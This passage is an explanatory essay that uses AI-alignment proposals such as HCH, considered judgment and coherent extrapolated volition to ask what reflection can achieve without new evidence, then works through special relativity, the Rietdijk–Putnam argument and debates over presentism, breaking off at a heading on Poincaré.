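# How empirical discoveries changed philosophical questions about time, mind and morality

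## What is deliberation without new observations, and who has proposed relying on it?

Scientific discoveries have several times changed questions that people considered philosophical. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity bears on whether the whole universe shares one present moment. Neuroscientists who recorded brain activity before simple movements reopened an argument about conscious choice. Evolutionary biologists have offered explanations of moral feeling that some philosophers take as a reason to doubt moral beliefs. Philosophers had argued about all three subjects long before scientists made these observations.

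That history matters for some proposals about artificial intelligence. Nobody has written a list of human values that they would trust a powerful AI system to follow to the letter, so some researchers have suggested an indirect instruction: the system should act on whatever people would endorse after long and careful reflection. But what people endorse depends partly on what they know. If they reflect for a thousand years without new observations, their conclusions still rest on what they knew at the start.

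Closed deliberation is reasoning that receives no new observations or experimental results after it starts, however long it lasts. The deliberators' starting evidence is everything they know or have on record when they begin, including records that nobody has yet read closely.

How much deliberation can achieve without new observations depends on whether the claims in question are a priori or empirical. A claim is a priori if reasoning alone can justify it, and empirical if justifying it requires observation. For example, it is a priori that 97 is a prime number and empirical that Mars has two moons. The distinction concerns what would justify a claim, not how someone learned it, so a child who learns from a teacher that 97 is prime has still learned an a priori truth. Philosophers disagree about whether questions about time, choice and morality are a priori or empirical, and many of these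 questions seem to have parts of both kinds.

### Humans Consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one of the best-known idealized processes of reflection, which he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay that compares several ways of understanding the idea, reproduces his original definition. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had such a machine. When Hugh asks the machine a question, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies.

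Suppose someone asks Hugh whether his village should repair its old bridge or replace it. Hugh splits the question, asking one copy of himself what the repair would cost and another what a new bridge would cost. The first copy splits its question again, asking other copies what steel costs, how many days the work would take, and how badly the beams under the deck have rusted. Copies whose questions are small enough answer them directly. Each copy further up combines the answers it receives and passes on the result, until Hugh has two figures to compare.

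If Hugh has never looked at the beams under the bridge, neither has any copy of him. The copy asked about the beams can reason from the bridge's age and the usual speed of rust, and it can ask ten thousand more copies to check its reasoning, but they all have the same memories as Hugh. HCH multiplies the time and attention that Hugh can spend on a problem without adding to what he has seen.

The definition doesn't specify what other resources Hugh has. A library would give him more starting evidence, but if he could phone a friend who would go and look at the beams, the process would no longer be closed to new observations. Christiano later extended the definition to what he called strong HCH, in which the person can have a longer exchange with the copies, and the original version became weak HCH. The change affects how hard a problem the copies can solve together, but it doesn't give them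 any new observations.

Researchers mostly use HCH as an ideal of what a trustworthy question-answering system would compute. Two methods of training AI systems are meant to approximate it. In iterated distillation and amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has the help of earlier versions of the model; in debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Ought, a research organisation, has also run experiments with real people. Participants evaluated claims about film reviews while each saw only one step of the argument, to find out how much a group can do when nobody sees the whole problem. Such experiments test whether people can divide up a question, but not what happens when the answer depends on a fact that no participant has.

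### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Christiano's earlier version of the idea, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, is more exact. He defined a person's considered judgment about a question as the answer they would give after consulting their own equally considered answers to every related question. The piece appeared on Arbital, a website that hosted technical explanations.

Let J be a function that takes a question Q and returns an answer, J(Q). A person receives Q and works on it for a few days. They can reason, write programs, talk to friends and run experiments, and they can also call on J, as often as they like, for the answer to any other question. At the end they write down an answer of their own. Call the whole procedure R, so that R(J) is the function that gives the person's final answer to each question when they have J to help them. One would expect R(J) to be at least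 as good as J, since the person can use J and then improve on it. J expresses the person's considered judgment when there is nothing left to improve:

J = R(J), or in full, J(Q) = R(J)(Q) for every question Q.

A function with this property is a fixed point of R. Further reflection of the same kind leaves it unchanged.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that such a J exists if J can be random, meaning that it may return different answers to the same question with different probabilities. Christiano represents questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each, and the possible random functions J form a closed, bounded and convex region. By the theorem, a continuous map from such a region to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

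The randomness is necessary because without it there may be no fixed point. Suppose that for some yes-or-no question, a person always asks J for its answer and then gives the opposite. No definite answer can be a fixed point, because the person would contradict it. But if J answers "yes" with probability p, the person answers "yes" with probability 1 − p. The two agree when p = 1 − p, so the fixed point is p = 1/2, a coin toss.

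So the equation guarantees only consistency. Christiano gives a more extreme example, an answer V that makes anyone who reads it reply with V to whatever question they are working on. V would also be a fixed point. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely, because people can answer some questions without asking for help, and he hoped that enough scrutiny at every step would catch the milder versions.

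His two examples of dividing a question into smaller ones happen to include one a priori question and one empirical question. The first is whether White can force a win in chess. The person considers each possible first move, asks J who wins from the resulting position, and so on down to positions that are already checkmate. Everything needed is in the rules, so the considered judgment of someone who had never watched a game could be perfect. The second is how long a flight will take, which depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination. Dividing that question into parts is useful, but answering it eventually requires finding out about the weather.

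The definition permits experiments, so considered judgment can draw on new observations, but only those the person can make in a few days. Christiano holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so every call to J replays the same few days with a different question. One replay could include a chemical test and another a telephone call to an observatory, and the answers could be pooled. No replay could include an experiment that takes ten years or needs an instrument nobody has yet built. According to Arbital, the considered answer to "Exactly how much does Mars weigh?" is accurate only if the person already knows enough to work it out or can collect the information in those few days. Christiano also treats "sufficiently complex computations" as "another kind of empirical fact", although a philosopher would call their results a priori. The person can still get the result of a long computation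 if it needs no more than a gigabyte of memory, by advancing it one step and asking J for the result of the rest.

Turning the definition into a working system leaves even less room for new observations. Christiano imagined a system in which the person does the work in only one case out of 100, and a very powerful prediction program predicts what the person would have answered in the other 99. If the person would have run an experiment, the program has to predict the result too, and it can do so only as well as its existing data allow. Christiano suggested feeding the program a continuing stream of sensor readings to keep its information about its surroundings current. He also doubted that the limit on experiments was a real drawback, since a machine that lacks a fact can look for it.

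### Indirect normativity

An earlier proposal by Christiano came closer to a closed process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term indirect normativity for the general approach, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the approach as a formula. The value U(w) of a possible world w is how good the person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the AI system should choose the action with the highest expected value of U.

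In this arrangement, the system works out what its actions would bring about, and it can keep observing the world to do so for as long as it operates. The reflection supplies the standard for judging those results good or bad. So even if the reflection uses no new observations, the system can still learn facts such as the weather or the weight of Mars. The worry is that the reflection would miss facts that would have changed the standard.

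Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify the reflection precisely. The proposal describes a person mathematically, using a model that reproduces recorded data about them. It then places the simulated person in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power and adopts whatever goal the person finally settles on. An AI system could pursue that goal without running the simulation if it had well-founded beliefs about the outcome, much as people have beliefs about what a friend would say. Christiano did not think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

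The goal is a self-contained definition that takes in no later data, and in that sense the simulated person has no contact with the outside world. With unlimited computing power, they could still create a community of colleagues, simulate whole worlds, search among these for one like Earth, and study it. Studying a simulation differs from observing the real world, because a simulation shows only what follows from the laws and starting conditions someone has put into it. To pick out the simulated worlds that resemble the real one, the person can compare them only with their own memories and the records they were given. The search would reveal any feature shared by all the simple worlds that fit those records, but where the worlds differ, the person could say which is more probable without being able to check.

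### Judges who know everything

Moral philosophers used idealized judges for decades before anyone applied them to AI, but they usually assumed that these judges were fully informed, not limited to what they already knew. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and has no personal stake. In 1986, Peter Railton defined what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. If Lonnie knew nothing of dehydration, no amount of reflection on his craving would have told him this.

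Richard Brandt allowed less information. In his 1979 book, a desire counts as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly recalls the relevant information. That information is limited to the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt's judge therefore has something very like starting evidence, and two people with the same temperament could have different rational desires because they lived in different centuries.

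Eliezer Yudkowsky brought full information into the discussion of AI in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would wish "if we knew more", thought faster and were more the people we wished to be, so far as those wishes agree. He illustrated the first clause with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should hand him box B, but only because the helper has already found out where the diamond is. *Epistemology of HCH* contrasts CEV, which sets a target without a method of reaching it, with HCH, which describes a procedure. Unlike HCH, CEV also takes a supply of facts for granted. Whether the resulting deliberation is closed depends on whether the AI system extrapolates once from fixed data or keeps learning and revising.

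A philosopher who only wants to define goodness can stipulate full information, but anyone who wants to build a system needs a source for the facts.

The main difficulty with full information is that it may not produce a single verdict. Rosati (1995) considers choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. The life someone chooses will shape who they become, and they will then value some of what that life makes possible. To compare the lives fairly, an adviser would have to appreciate each as the people living it do, but the traits needed to understand one life from the inside may be incompatible with those needed to understand another. Don Loeb (1995) also doubted that full information settles what is good for a person. The order in which someone learns the facts might matter too, since a person who lived the religious life first might judge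 the secular one differently. If these critics are right, some disagreements would remain after every possible observation, and missing evidence would not explain all the failures of closed deliberation.

### What a discovery can supply

All actual deliberation starts from some evidence, so it is closed only to a degree, and cases differ mostly in their starting evidence. Christiano thought that someone could arrive at something as good as contemporary physics by going through all possible theories in unlimited detail and using their considered judgment to decide which best explains our observations. That may be so for a person who has today's observations. A person with the records of 1700 would have far fewer observations to explain, and many more theories would fit them. Any answer about whether reflection alone could have reached a given conclusion therefore needs to specify the date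 at which the reflection starts.

A discovery can give philosophy a new possibility, deciding evidence or undermining evidence, and one discovery may supply more than one of these. The labels are for convenience and are not standard terms in the literature. A new possibility is an option nobody had considered. In the example of Hugh's bridge, someone might walk upstream and find a shallow place where carts can cross, so that the village may need no bridge at all. Deciding evidence is a reason to choose between options that were already known, as when an engineer climbs under the deck and finds the beams rusted through. Undermining evidence is a reason to distrust the source of a belief already held. The villagers would have this if they learned that the surveyor who vouched for the old bridge owns the firm that would repair it, although they would have learned nothing about the beams.

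Lacking some of these harms a closed deliberation more than lacking others. With enough patience, Hugh's copies might think of a river crossing by themselves, since imagining an option takes no instrument. They cannot produce the engineer's report, but they can work out in advance what the village should do if the beams are sound and if they are not. The surveyor is a harder case because Hugh trusts him, and so does every copy. Unless one of them thinks to ask who owns the repair firm, they can deliberate for a thousand years without doubting his word.

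## Did relativity show that there is no universal present?

Before 1905, nearly everyone who argued about time assumed that at any moment there is one fact about what is happening everywhere in the universe, even if people don't know what is happening in distant places. Einstein's special theory of relativity gave physicists reasons to drop this assumption, and philosophers still disagree about how much follows.

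### Time before relativity

In physics, an event is something that happens at a definite place and instant, such as a lamp switching on. In Isaac Newton's physics, the time between two events is the same for all observers, however they move, and two events are simultaneous when that time is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) explains that simultaneity therefore divides the history of the universe into layers of simultaneous events. If A is simultaneous with B, and B with C, then A is simultaneous with C, so no event can belong to two layers. The layers have a single order from earlier to later, and every observer would find the same events in the same layer.

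Presentism, the view that only what is present exists, fits this picture well. On this view, dinosaurs no longer exist and next year's harvest does not exist yet. According to eternalism, past, present and future things exist equally, and "now" works like "here", picking out the speaker's position without giving it special importance. An intermediate view, often called the growing block, counts the past and present as real but not the future. Newton's physics was compatible with all three views, and it supplied what presentists needed, a present moment that is the same for everyone.

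### Einstein's definition of simultaneity

Einstein (1905) pointed out in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* that when someone says a train arrives at 7 o'clock, they mean that it arrives at the same time as the hand of a watch points to 7. This is clear enough if the watch is on the platform, but if it is in another city, we need a rule for synchronizing clocks in the two places.

Einstein's rule uses light. Suppose a flash leaves clock A when A reads t_A, bounces off a mirror beside clock B when B reads t_B, and returns to A when A reads t′_A. By definition, the clocks agree if the light took as long to go as to come back:

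t_B − t_A = t′_A − t_B

If the flash leaves at 12:00 and returns at 12:10, clock B should have read 12:05 when the light reached it. Two distant events are simultaneous if clocks set this way, one beside each event, show the same time.

A frame of reference is a system of positions and clock times attached to an observer in a given state of motion. Einstein combined his definition with the postulates that the laws of physics take the same form in every frame moving at constant velocity, and that light crosses empty space at the same speed whatever the motion of its source. So all observers moving at constant velocity measure the same speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, in every direction.

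A thought experiment shows what this does to simultaneity. A very long rod flies lengthwise at half the speed of light past a row of clocks that agree with one another. Each end of the rod carries a clock that always shows the same time as whichever clock in the row it is passing. In the frame of the row, the rod is 3 light-seconds long, a light-second being the distance light travels in a second. A flash leaves the rear end at 0 seconds. Because the front end is moving away, the light gains on it by only half a light-second each second and takes 6 seconds to reach it. On the way back, the rear end is moving toward the light, so the trip takes only 2 seconds and the light arrives when the rear clock reads 8 seconds.

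Observers riding on the rod apply Einstein's definition. For them the rod is at rest and light travels equally fast both ways, so the front clock should have read 4, halfway between 0 and 8, when the light arrived, but it read 6. They conclude that the clocks on the rod disagree by 2 seconds. People standing beside the row also apply the definition correctly, and they find that the clocks agree.

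One of the Lorentz transformations, the equations that convert measurements in one frame into measurements in another, gives the general rule:

Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here Δt is the time between two events in the first frame, and Δt′ is the time between them in the second. The second frame moves at speed v relative to the first, Δx is the distance between the events along that direction of motion, measured in the first frame, and c is the speed of light. The factor γ equals 1 when v is zero and grows without limit as v approaches c. If the events are simultaneous in the second frame, Δt′ is zero, so Δt = vΔx/c². They are therefore not simultaneous in the first frame unless v or Δx is zero.

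The formula also limits how far observers can disagree. They can put two events in opposite orders only if vΔx/c² is larger than Δt. Since v is always less than c, this requires Δx to be greater than cΔt, which means that light could not get from one event to the other in the time between them. Physicists call such events spacelike separated. If one event could have caused another, all observers agree about which came first.

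### The present in another galaxy

Suppose that Alice walks along a pavement at 1.4 metres per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, and passes someone standing still. This example treats the galaxy as at rest relative to the pavement. Alice's speed is about 4.7 billionths of the speed of light, and multiplying that fraction by 2.5 million years gives 0.0117 years, or 4.3 days. As she passes, the events happening now in Andromeda in her frame are 4.3 days in the future in the standing person's frame. If she were walking the other way, the events happening now in Andromeda in her frame would be 4.3 days in the past in the standing person's frame.

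The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used a similar example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Two people walk past each other in opposite directions. At the moment they pass, the Andromedans have already launched an invasion fleet in one walker's frame, while in the other's they may still be deciding whether to send it.

Neither walker can see any of this yet, because light from the launch will take 2.5 million years to reach them. As they pass each other, they both see the same old light from Andromeda. They disagree only about how to date events that neither can yet know about. The disagreement is smaller for closer events. For someone on the far side of the Earth, 12,700 kilometres away, Alice's walking shifts "now" by about two ten-billionths of a second. Nobody could have sensed so small a difference, so it isn't surprising that people believed in a single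 shared present.

### Clocks that travel

The same equations imply that a moving clock runs slow. Einstein calculated that if one of two synchronized clocks makes a round trip at speed v while the other stays put, the moving clock will return about ½tv²/c² behind, where t is the duration of the trip. We can check this prediction by comparing the clocks side by side, but we can't check a claim about what is happening now in Andromeda that way. Einstein added that a clock at the equator should run slower than one at a pole. At sea level it doesn't, because the Earth bulges at the equator and a gravitational effect that he worked out only later cancels the difference.

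In October 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating took four caesium atomic clocks round the world on ordinary airliners, once eastward and once westward, and compared them with reference clocks at the US Naval Observatory. A plane flying east moves with the Earth's rotation and a plane flying west moves against it, so the eastbound clocks travelled faster than the clocks on the ground and the westbound clocks travelled slower. According to general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, clocks also run faster higher up. The table gives the results in billionths of a second, with a minus sign where the flown clocks lost time.

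| Direction | Predicted from speed | Predicted from height | Total predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastward | −184 ± 18 | +144 ± 14 | −40 ± 23 | −59 ± 10 |
| Westward | +96 ± 10 | +179 ± 18 | +275 ± 21 | +273 ± 7 |

Satellite navigation depends on the same two effects. The clocks on GPS satellites lose about 7 millionths of a second a day because of their speed and gain about 45 because of their height, a net gain of 38. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers build a correction into the clocks. When the first GPS caesium clock went into orbit in 1977, its operators left the correction off for about 20 days as a test. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with a predicted 446.5.

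Later tests are far more exact. In 2010 James Chou and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology detected the slowing in clocks based on single aluminium ions moving at less than 10 metres per second, about the speed of a sprinter. In 2014 Benjamin Botermann and colleagues used lithium ions as clocks and sent them round a ring at 34% of the speed of light. The predicted slowing at that speed is about 6%, and their result agreed with the theory to within about two parts in a billion.

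None of these experiments measures which distant events are simultaneous. To check that light takes equally long in each direction, an experimenter would need synchronized clocks at both ends, but Einstein's rule uses the light signal itself to synchronize them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach therefore treated the rule as one choice among many. He wrote it as t_B = t_A + ε(t′_A − t_A), where ε can be any number between 0 and 1, and Einstein chose ½. *Chukchi Myths perspective on Special Relativity* (2025) points out that simultaneity can even be defined so that all observers agree about it, without contradicting any prediction of the theory, and credits Frank Tangherlini's 1958 dissertation with discovering this. The paper concludes that Einstein's important discovery was that nature contains no objective simultaneity. It treats the variation of simultaneity with motion as a secondary result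 of how he defined it.

Other philosophers think that Einstein's choice is more than a convention. In *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future*, Stein (1991) regards a 1977 proof by David Malament as conclusive. Malament showed that, under weak conditions, Einstein's relation is the only one that the geometry of relativity supplies for an observer in a given state of motion. Einstein's own position is easy to misread because, in the standard English translation, he claims that a common time for distant clocks "cannot be defined at all" without his rule. In a note on the text, the historian of physics John Norton corrects the sentence to say only that the rule now makes it possible to determine a common time. Both sides can agree that no experiment has identified one universal layer of simultaneous events.

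### Bergson's mistake

Henri Bergson, then the best-known philosopher in France, tried to defend a single universal time. He debated Einstein in Paris on 6 April 1922 and published a book about relativity, *Duration and Simultaneity*, the same year. He accepted Einstein's equations but denied that they describe several real times. He held that real time is time that somebody lives through, and that the slowed time of a moving traveller is only a figure that a stationary observer attributes to the traveller.

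Bergson's main example came from the physicist Paul Langevin, who had described a traveller who leaves the Earth at nearly the speed of light and returns two years older to find that two centuries have passed. In Bergson's version, Peter stays at home and Paul travels. Bergson argued that their situations are interchangeable, since each can regard himself as at rest and the other as moving, and that the real Paul therefore lives through as much time as Peter.

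But the situations are not interchangeable, because Paul has to turn round to come home and Peter does not. The equations imply that Paul's clock will be behind when they meet, and several physicists told Bergson so at the time. Hafele and Keating later flew clocks on a small-scale version of the journey Langevin had imagined for his traveller. When two clocks on the same table show different times, the difference can't be something that one observer merely attributes to the other. Bergson could have found his mistake without the flights, since it was about what the theory implied.

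Bergson had a better point about experience. Einstein's definition relies on someone noticing that two things happen together in one place, such as the return of a flash and the reading of a clock. Bergson held that this experience of a present came before any measurement and needed its own philosophical account. Reasonable Faith's *Bergson Was Right about Relativity (Well, Partly)*, which sympathizes with him on this, reports that Einstein instead treated the presentness of events as a subjective feature of experience. Clock readings do not establish this view, and defending it requires an argument from the relativity of simultaneity to the claim that no present is objectively special.

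### The Rietdijk–Putnam argument

The Dutch physicist Cornelis Rietdijk published such an argument in 1966. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam independently made much the same argument in *Time and Physical Geometry* (1967), and Nicholas Maxwell offered another version in 1985. *The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument*, a survey of the debate, presents their shared reasoning as an attempt to derive a contradiction from presentism.

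Suppose Alice is again walking towards Andromeda and, at the same time in her frame, an Andromedan called Carol is walking towards Earth at the same pace. By the same calculation as before, "now" on Earth in Carol's frame is 8.5 days after Alice's walk. Suppose also that a street lamp beside the pavement blows at exactly that time. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Whatever is present for an observer is real for that observer, and nothing else is. This is presentism.
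2. Carol's walk is present for Alice, so it is real for Alice.
3. The blowing of the lamp is present for Carol, so it is real for Carol.
4. If Carol's walk is real for Alice, and the blowing of the lamp is real for Carol, then the blowing of the lamp is real for Alice.
5. So the blowing of the lamp is real for Alice.
6. But it is 8.5 days in Alice's future, so according to presentism it is not real for her.

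Rietdijk and Putnam escaped the contradiction by accepting that future events are real. With other speeds and distances, the argument can be extended to any past or future event. Putnam acknowledged that this extension needs enough observers in the right places, and he allowed any physical system to count as an observer, even an electromagnetic field. He also assumed that at least one other observer is real and could be moving relative to him. Czerniawski, who translated Putnam's assumptions into formal logic, removed the word "me" by making the same claim about every observer. Putnam declared the problem "solved by physics and not by philosophy".

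Rietdijk also concluded that everything is predetermined and nobody has free will. *The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument* explains that this confuses two ideas. An event is determined if earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix what it will be, and determinate if there is a fact about what it will be. The outcome of tomorrow's quantum measurement might be as real as the outcome of yesterday's, even if nothing today causes it. So even a successful version of the argument would show only that the future is determinate.

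The fourth step requires "real for" to be transitive, meaning that if x is real for y and y is real for z, then x is real for z. Many relations are not transitive. Ann can be Ben's next-door neighbour, and Ben can be Carl's, without Ann being Carl's. Putnam saw that he needed transitivity and defended it with a principle that there are no privileged observers. If he counted as real whatever is simultaneous with him in his own frame, the relation would be transitive, but his frame would be privileged. Letting each observer use their own frame would avoid that problem, but the relation would no longer be transitive. Putnam wanted both transitivity and equal treatment of observers, so he gave up the claim that only present things are real.

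Savitt, in *Chronogeometrical Determinism and the Local Present*, replies that simultaneity cannot transfer reality in this way. Simultaneity is a relation between two events in Newton's physics, but in relativity it also depends on a frame, and it is transitive only within a single frame. The step from Alice to Carol uses Alice's frame, while the step from Carol to the lamp uses Carol's. There is no frame in which the lamp blows at the same time as Alice passes.

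A presentist could accept this and say that what is real also depends on the frame. But then Alice could change what exists in Andromeda by stopping to tie her shoelace. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that existence could not be relative without losing its meaning, and the philosopher Craig Callender has called the idea "more or less nonsense". Lawrence Sklar saw nothing objectionable in principle about relative existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Gödel's remark isn't decisive, since thoughtful people before 1905 might have said the same about simultaneity.

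### Stein's reply

Howard Stein kept transitivity and rejected the distant present. He answered Rietdijk and Putnam in 1968, and returned to the subject in 1991 after Maxwell revived their argument. For Stein, anyone who insists on facts about what is present far away is begging the question, because relativity rejects such facts. He asked what it could mean, using only the geometry of the theory and the direction of time, for one event to be already definite as of another. He wanted the relation to satisfy four conditions:

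- Every event is definite as of itself.
- If b is definite as of a, then whatever is definite as of b is also definite as of a.
- Everything in an event's causal past is definite as of that event. The causal past consists of the events from which light, or anything slower, could have arrived.
- For every event, there are others that are not yet definite.

Stein proved that only one relation satisfies these conditions, the one on which the events definite as of a are a itself and those in its causal past. Suppose that an event spacelike separated from a were also definite as of a. If space-time has no built-in unit of distance, all spacelike separated pairs are geometrically equivalent, so the relation would have to hold for every such pair. But any event can be reached from any other in two spacelike steps, like those from Alice to Carol and from Carol to the lamp. By transitivity, every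 event would then be definite as of every other, which violates the last condition. The same contradiction follows if an event in a's future is definite as of a, because that event's past includes events spacelike separated from a. Stein gave a slightly longer proof for a geometry that does have a built-in unit.

The proof follows the same two steps as Putnam's argument but uses the result to reject the starting point. As Alice passes, events in Andromeda have become definite only up to 2.5 million years ago. Neither the launch of the fleet nor Carol's walk is definite yet, and the future remains open.

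Several critics have tried to restore the eternalist conclusion. Callender adds to Stein's conditions the requirement that at least one event share its present with another, so that each is definite as of the other. The only relation that meets all the conditions makes every event definite as of every other. Stein's relation fails the new condition because it gives each event a present containing only that event. The choice between the two relations therefore depends on whether a present can consist of a single event, and Stein's theorem doesn't answer that question.

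Tomasz Bigaj suggests that if "definite as of" is transitive, "still open as of" should be too. On Stein's account, Alice's walk is still open as of Carol's, and Carol's is still open as of when the lamp blows. If openness is transitive, Alice's walk is also still open when the lamp blows, although by then it is 8.5 days in the past. This contradiction arises only if one accepts that openness is transitive. Maxwell had relied on a similar assumption about events that are indefinite for each other, and Stein could see no compelling reason for it.

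Rob Clifton and Mark Hogarth investigated whether a wider present is possible if what has become definite can depend on the observer's path through space-time. Savitt reports that it is still not possible if observers must agree, when they meet, about what has become definite. Alice and the person she passes, for example, would disagree about Andromeda if each used the present of their own frame.

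Robert Weingard proposed another repair in 1972, starting from the claim that simultaneity is conventional. If a suitable choice of ε can make any event spacelike separated from Alice's walk simultaneous with it, one might count all such events as present. In Andromeda, they would span five million years. Two steps then reach every event in the universe, but only if "real for" is transitive, so the old objection still applies. In *Causal Order, Temporal Order, and Becoming in Special Relativity*, Ben-Yami draws the opposite lesson from conventionality. He reconstructs the Rietdijk–Putnam argument to avoid some standard objections, then argues that it is unsound if there is no fact about which distant events are simultaneous. Someone who thinks there is a hidden fact about distant simultaneity could still use the argument, as long as that fact varies with the observer's motion.

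### What presentists can still say

Presentists can avoid the Rietdijk–Putnam argument by limiting the present to the event here and now, which doesn't depend on anybody's frame. But then nothing else exists. Stein called this result a "peculiarly extreme (but pluralistic!) form of solipsism", solipsism being the view that only oneself exists. His own relation avoids this by counting the causal past as definite, which makes it closer to a growing block than to presentism.

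William Godfrey-Smith suggested a larger present consisting of the events whose light is arriving now, which lie on the past light cone. This present is also independent of frames, and it matches what people see when they look at the sky. But astronomers receive radiation emitted about 13.8 billion years ago, soon after the Big Bang, and its emission would count as a present event. Putnam had already objected to tying reality to one observer's light cone, because someone too far away for any signal to have reached us might not count as existing now, yet it could later become true that they had existed.

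A different defence keeps a universal present but accepts that nobody can detect it. The logician Arthur Prior thought it respectable to say that relativity shows only that in some cases we can never find out whether something is happening now. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz's theory leaves room for this view. It holds that light waves travel through an ether at absolute rest, and that objects moving through the ether contract and their clocks slow down by just enough to hide their motion. Modern defenders, especially the philosopher and theologian William Lane Craig, drop the ether but keep one privileged frame of reference, whose "now" is the real one. Craig believes that the experience of time passing and his view of God's relation to time give independent reasons to accept such a frame.

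No experiment could refute this theory, because it makes the same predictions as Einstein's. Critics object that it adds something undetectable to physics unnecessarily. Yuri Balashov and Michel Janssen made a more specific criticism in their 2003 article *Presentism and Relativity*. Atomic clocks, decaying particles and measuring rods depend on different forces, yet motion affects them all by the same factor. In Craig's theory, they argue, it is a coincidence that the laws governing these forces all have the form needed to hide the privileged frame. If space-time has the geometry that Hermann Minkowski gave it in 1908, that geometry explains why the laws share this form. The criticism assumes that geometry can explain laws. Harvey Brown, a philosopher of physics who isn't defending presentism, thinks that the geometry only summarizes what the laws have in common. If he is right, neither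 theory explains why they share this form.

Quantum mechanics could give the privileged frame a physical role. In some versions of the theory, measuring a particle makes its state collapse suddenly from a mixture of possibilities to a single one. If the particle is entangled with a distant partner, both states change together. One objection to such theories, listed in *Demystifying Relativistic Quantum Collapse* (2026), is that an instantaneous collapse would have to occur along one layer of space-time and so would seem to privilege that layer. Suppose that Alice and Bob, moving relative to each other, each describe measurements on two distant entangled particles. In Alice's frame, the left particle is measured first and that measurement changes both particles, while in Bob's frame the measurement on the right particle comes first and changes both. If collapse is a real process, it seems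 that they can't both be correct.

This is still weak support for presentism. Many-worlds theories have no collapse, and in 2006 Roderich Tumulka constructed a collapse theory that needs no privileged frame. Nobody can use entangled particles to send a message faster than light, so the particles would not reveal a privileged frame even if one existed. Callender adds that presentists would still need a reason to think that the layers along which quantum states collapse are the ones that successively become present.

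Presentists can draw on astronomical observation and propose that the universal present is a layer of space-time in which cosmic time is the same everywhere. General relativity allows many possible universes, and those in which matter is spread evenly divide naturally into such layers. Observers who move with the average matter around them see the radiation left over from the Big Bang as equally bright in every direction, and clocks travelling with them measure a shared cosmic time. Astronomers use this time when they say that the universe is 13.8 billion years old.

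The Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the cosmic microwave background, so the cosmic "now" in Andromeda can differ from "now" in the Sun's frame by up to about 3,000 years. The proposed present is therefore not one that anybody experiences or reads from a clock, though that is no objection to presentism. There are more serious problems with how cosmic time is defined. Matter is spread only roughly evenly, and only on very large scales, and Dennis Dieks argues that both the scale over which to average it and the method of averaging are partly arbitrary. Cosmic time also depends on how matter happens to be arranged. In 1949 Gödel found solutions of Einstein's equations for rotating universes that have no global time. A presentist who relies on cosmic time must either say that presentism would be false in such a universe or explain why existence depends on the arrangement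 of matter.

### What physics excludes and leaves open

Presentists can no longer get a universal present from physics, as they could from Newton's theory. The laws of special relativity do not need a single division of events into past, present and future, and clocks and light signals do not reveal one. Presentists can still add a privileged frame or take one from cosmology, but they have to justify the choice.

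Relativity also undermined an old reason for believing in a universal present, which is that people seem to experience one. Dieks argues that an experience occupies a small region and a short time, and that spacelike separated events cannot influence it. Alice's experience of time passing as she walks would therefore be the same whichever events in Andromeda were present, so it can't be evidence that a particular set of them is present.

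Getting from there to eternalism requires a further premise about what is real. *On Dingle's rebuttal of the special theory of relativity* (2026) concludes that the simultaneity of distant events is not part of objective reality because only the events themselves are. That follows if objective reality contains only what the theory describes, which is what Prior doubted. Norton makes a related complaint about the Rietdijk–Putnam argument. Special relativity has no term for an event's being real or determinate, so anyone who draws conclusions about reality from it has brought the term in from elsewhere.

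It may not be clear what presentists and eternalists disagree about. Both sides think "dinosaurs exist" is false if it is in the present tense, and true if it means that dinosaurs existed, exist or will exist. Some philosophers conclude that the dispute is verbal, while others are still looking for a sentence that one side must accept and the other reject. As Savitt notes, Putnam changed his mind, and wrote in 2008 that whether the past and future are real is a pseudo-question.

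One part of the dispute could still depend on an experiment. Unlike standard quantum mechanics, some collapse theories predict that matter gives off faint radiation or warms up very slightly. Experimenters have looked for these effects and so far found none. If they did find them, and only theories with a privileged frame could account for the details, presentists would have physical evidence for such a frame. They would still have to answer Callender's question of why that frame should be the one in which things come to exist.

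## Could the relativity of simultaneity have been found by thought alone?

Einstein's 1905 paper followed decades of experiments on light, electricity and magnetism, but much of its reasoning can be done without them. At least one mathematician had already asked what people mean when they say that distant events happen at the same time. Physicists later found that most of special relativity follows from assumptions Galileo could have accepted. People reasoning without new experiments might therefore have discovered a good part of the theory, depending on the evidence they started with.

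### Poincaré's doubts

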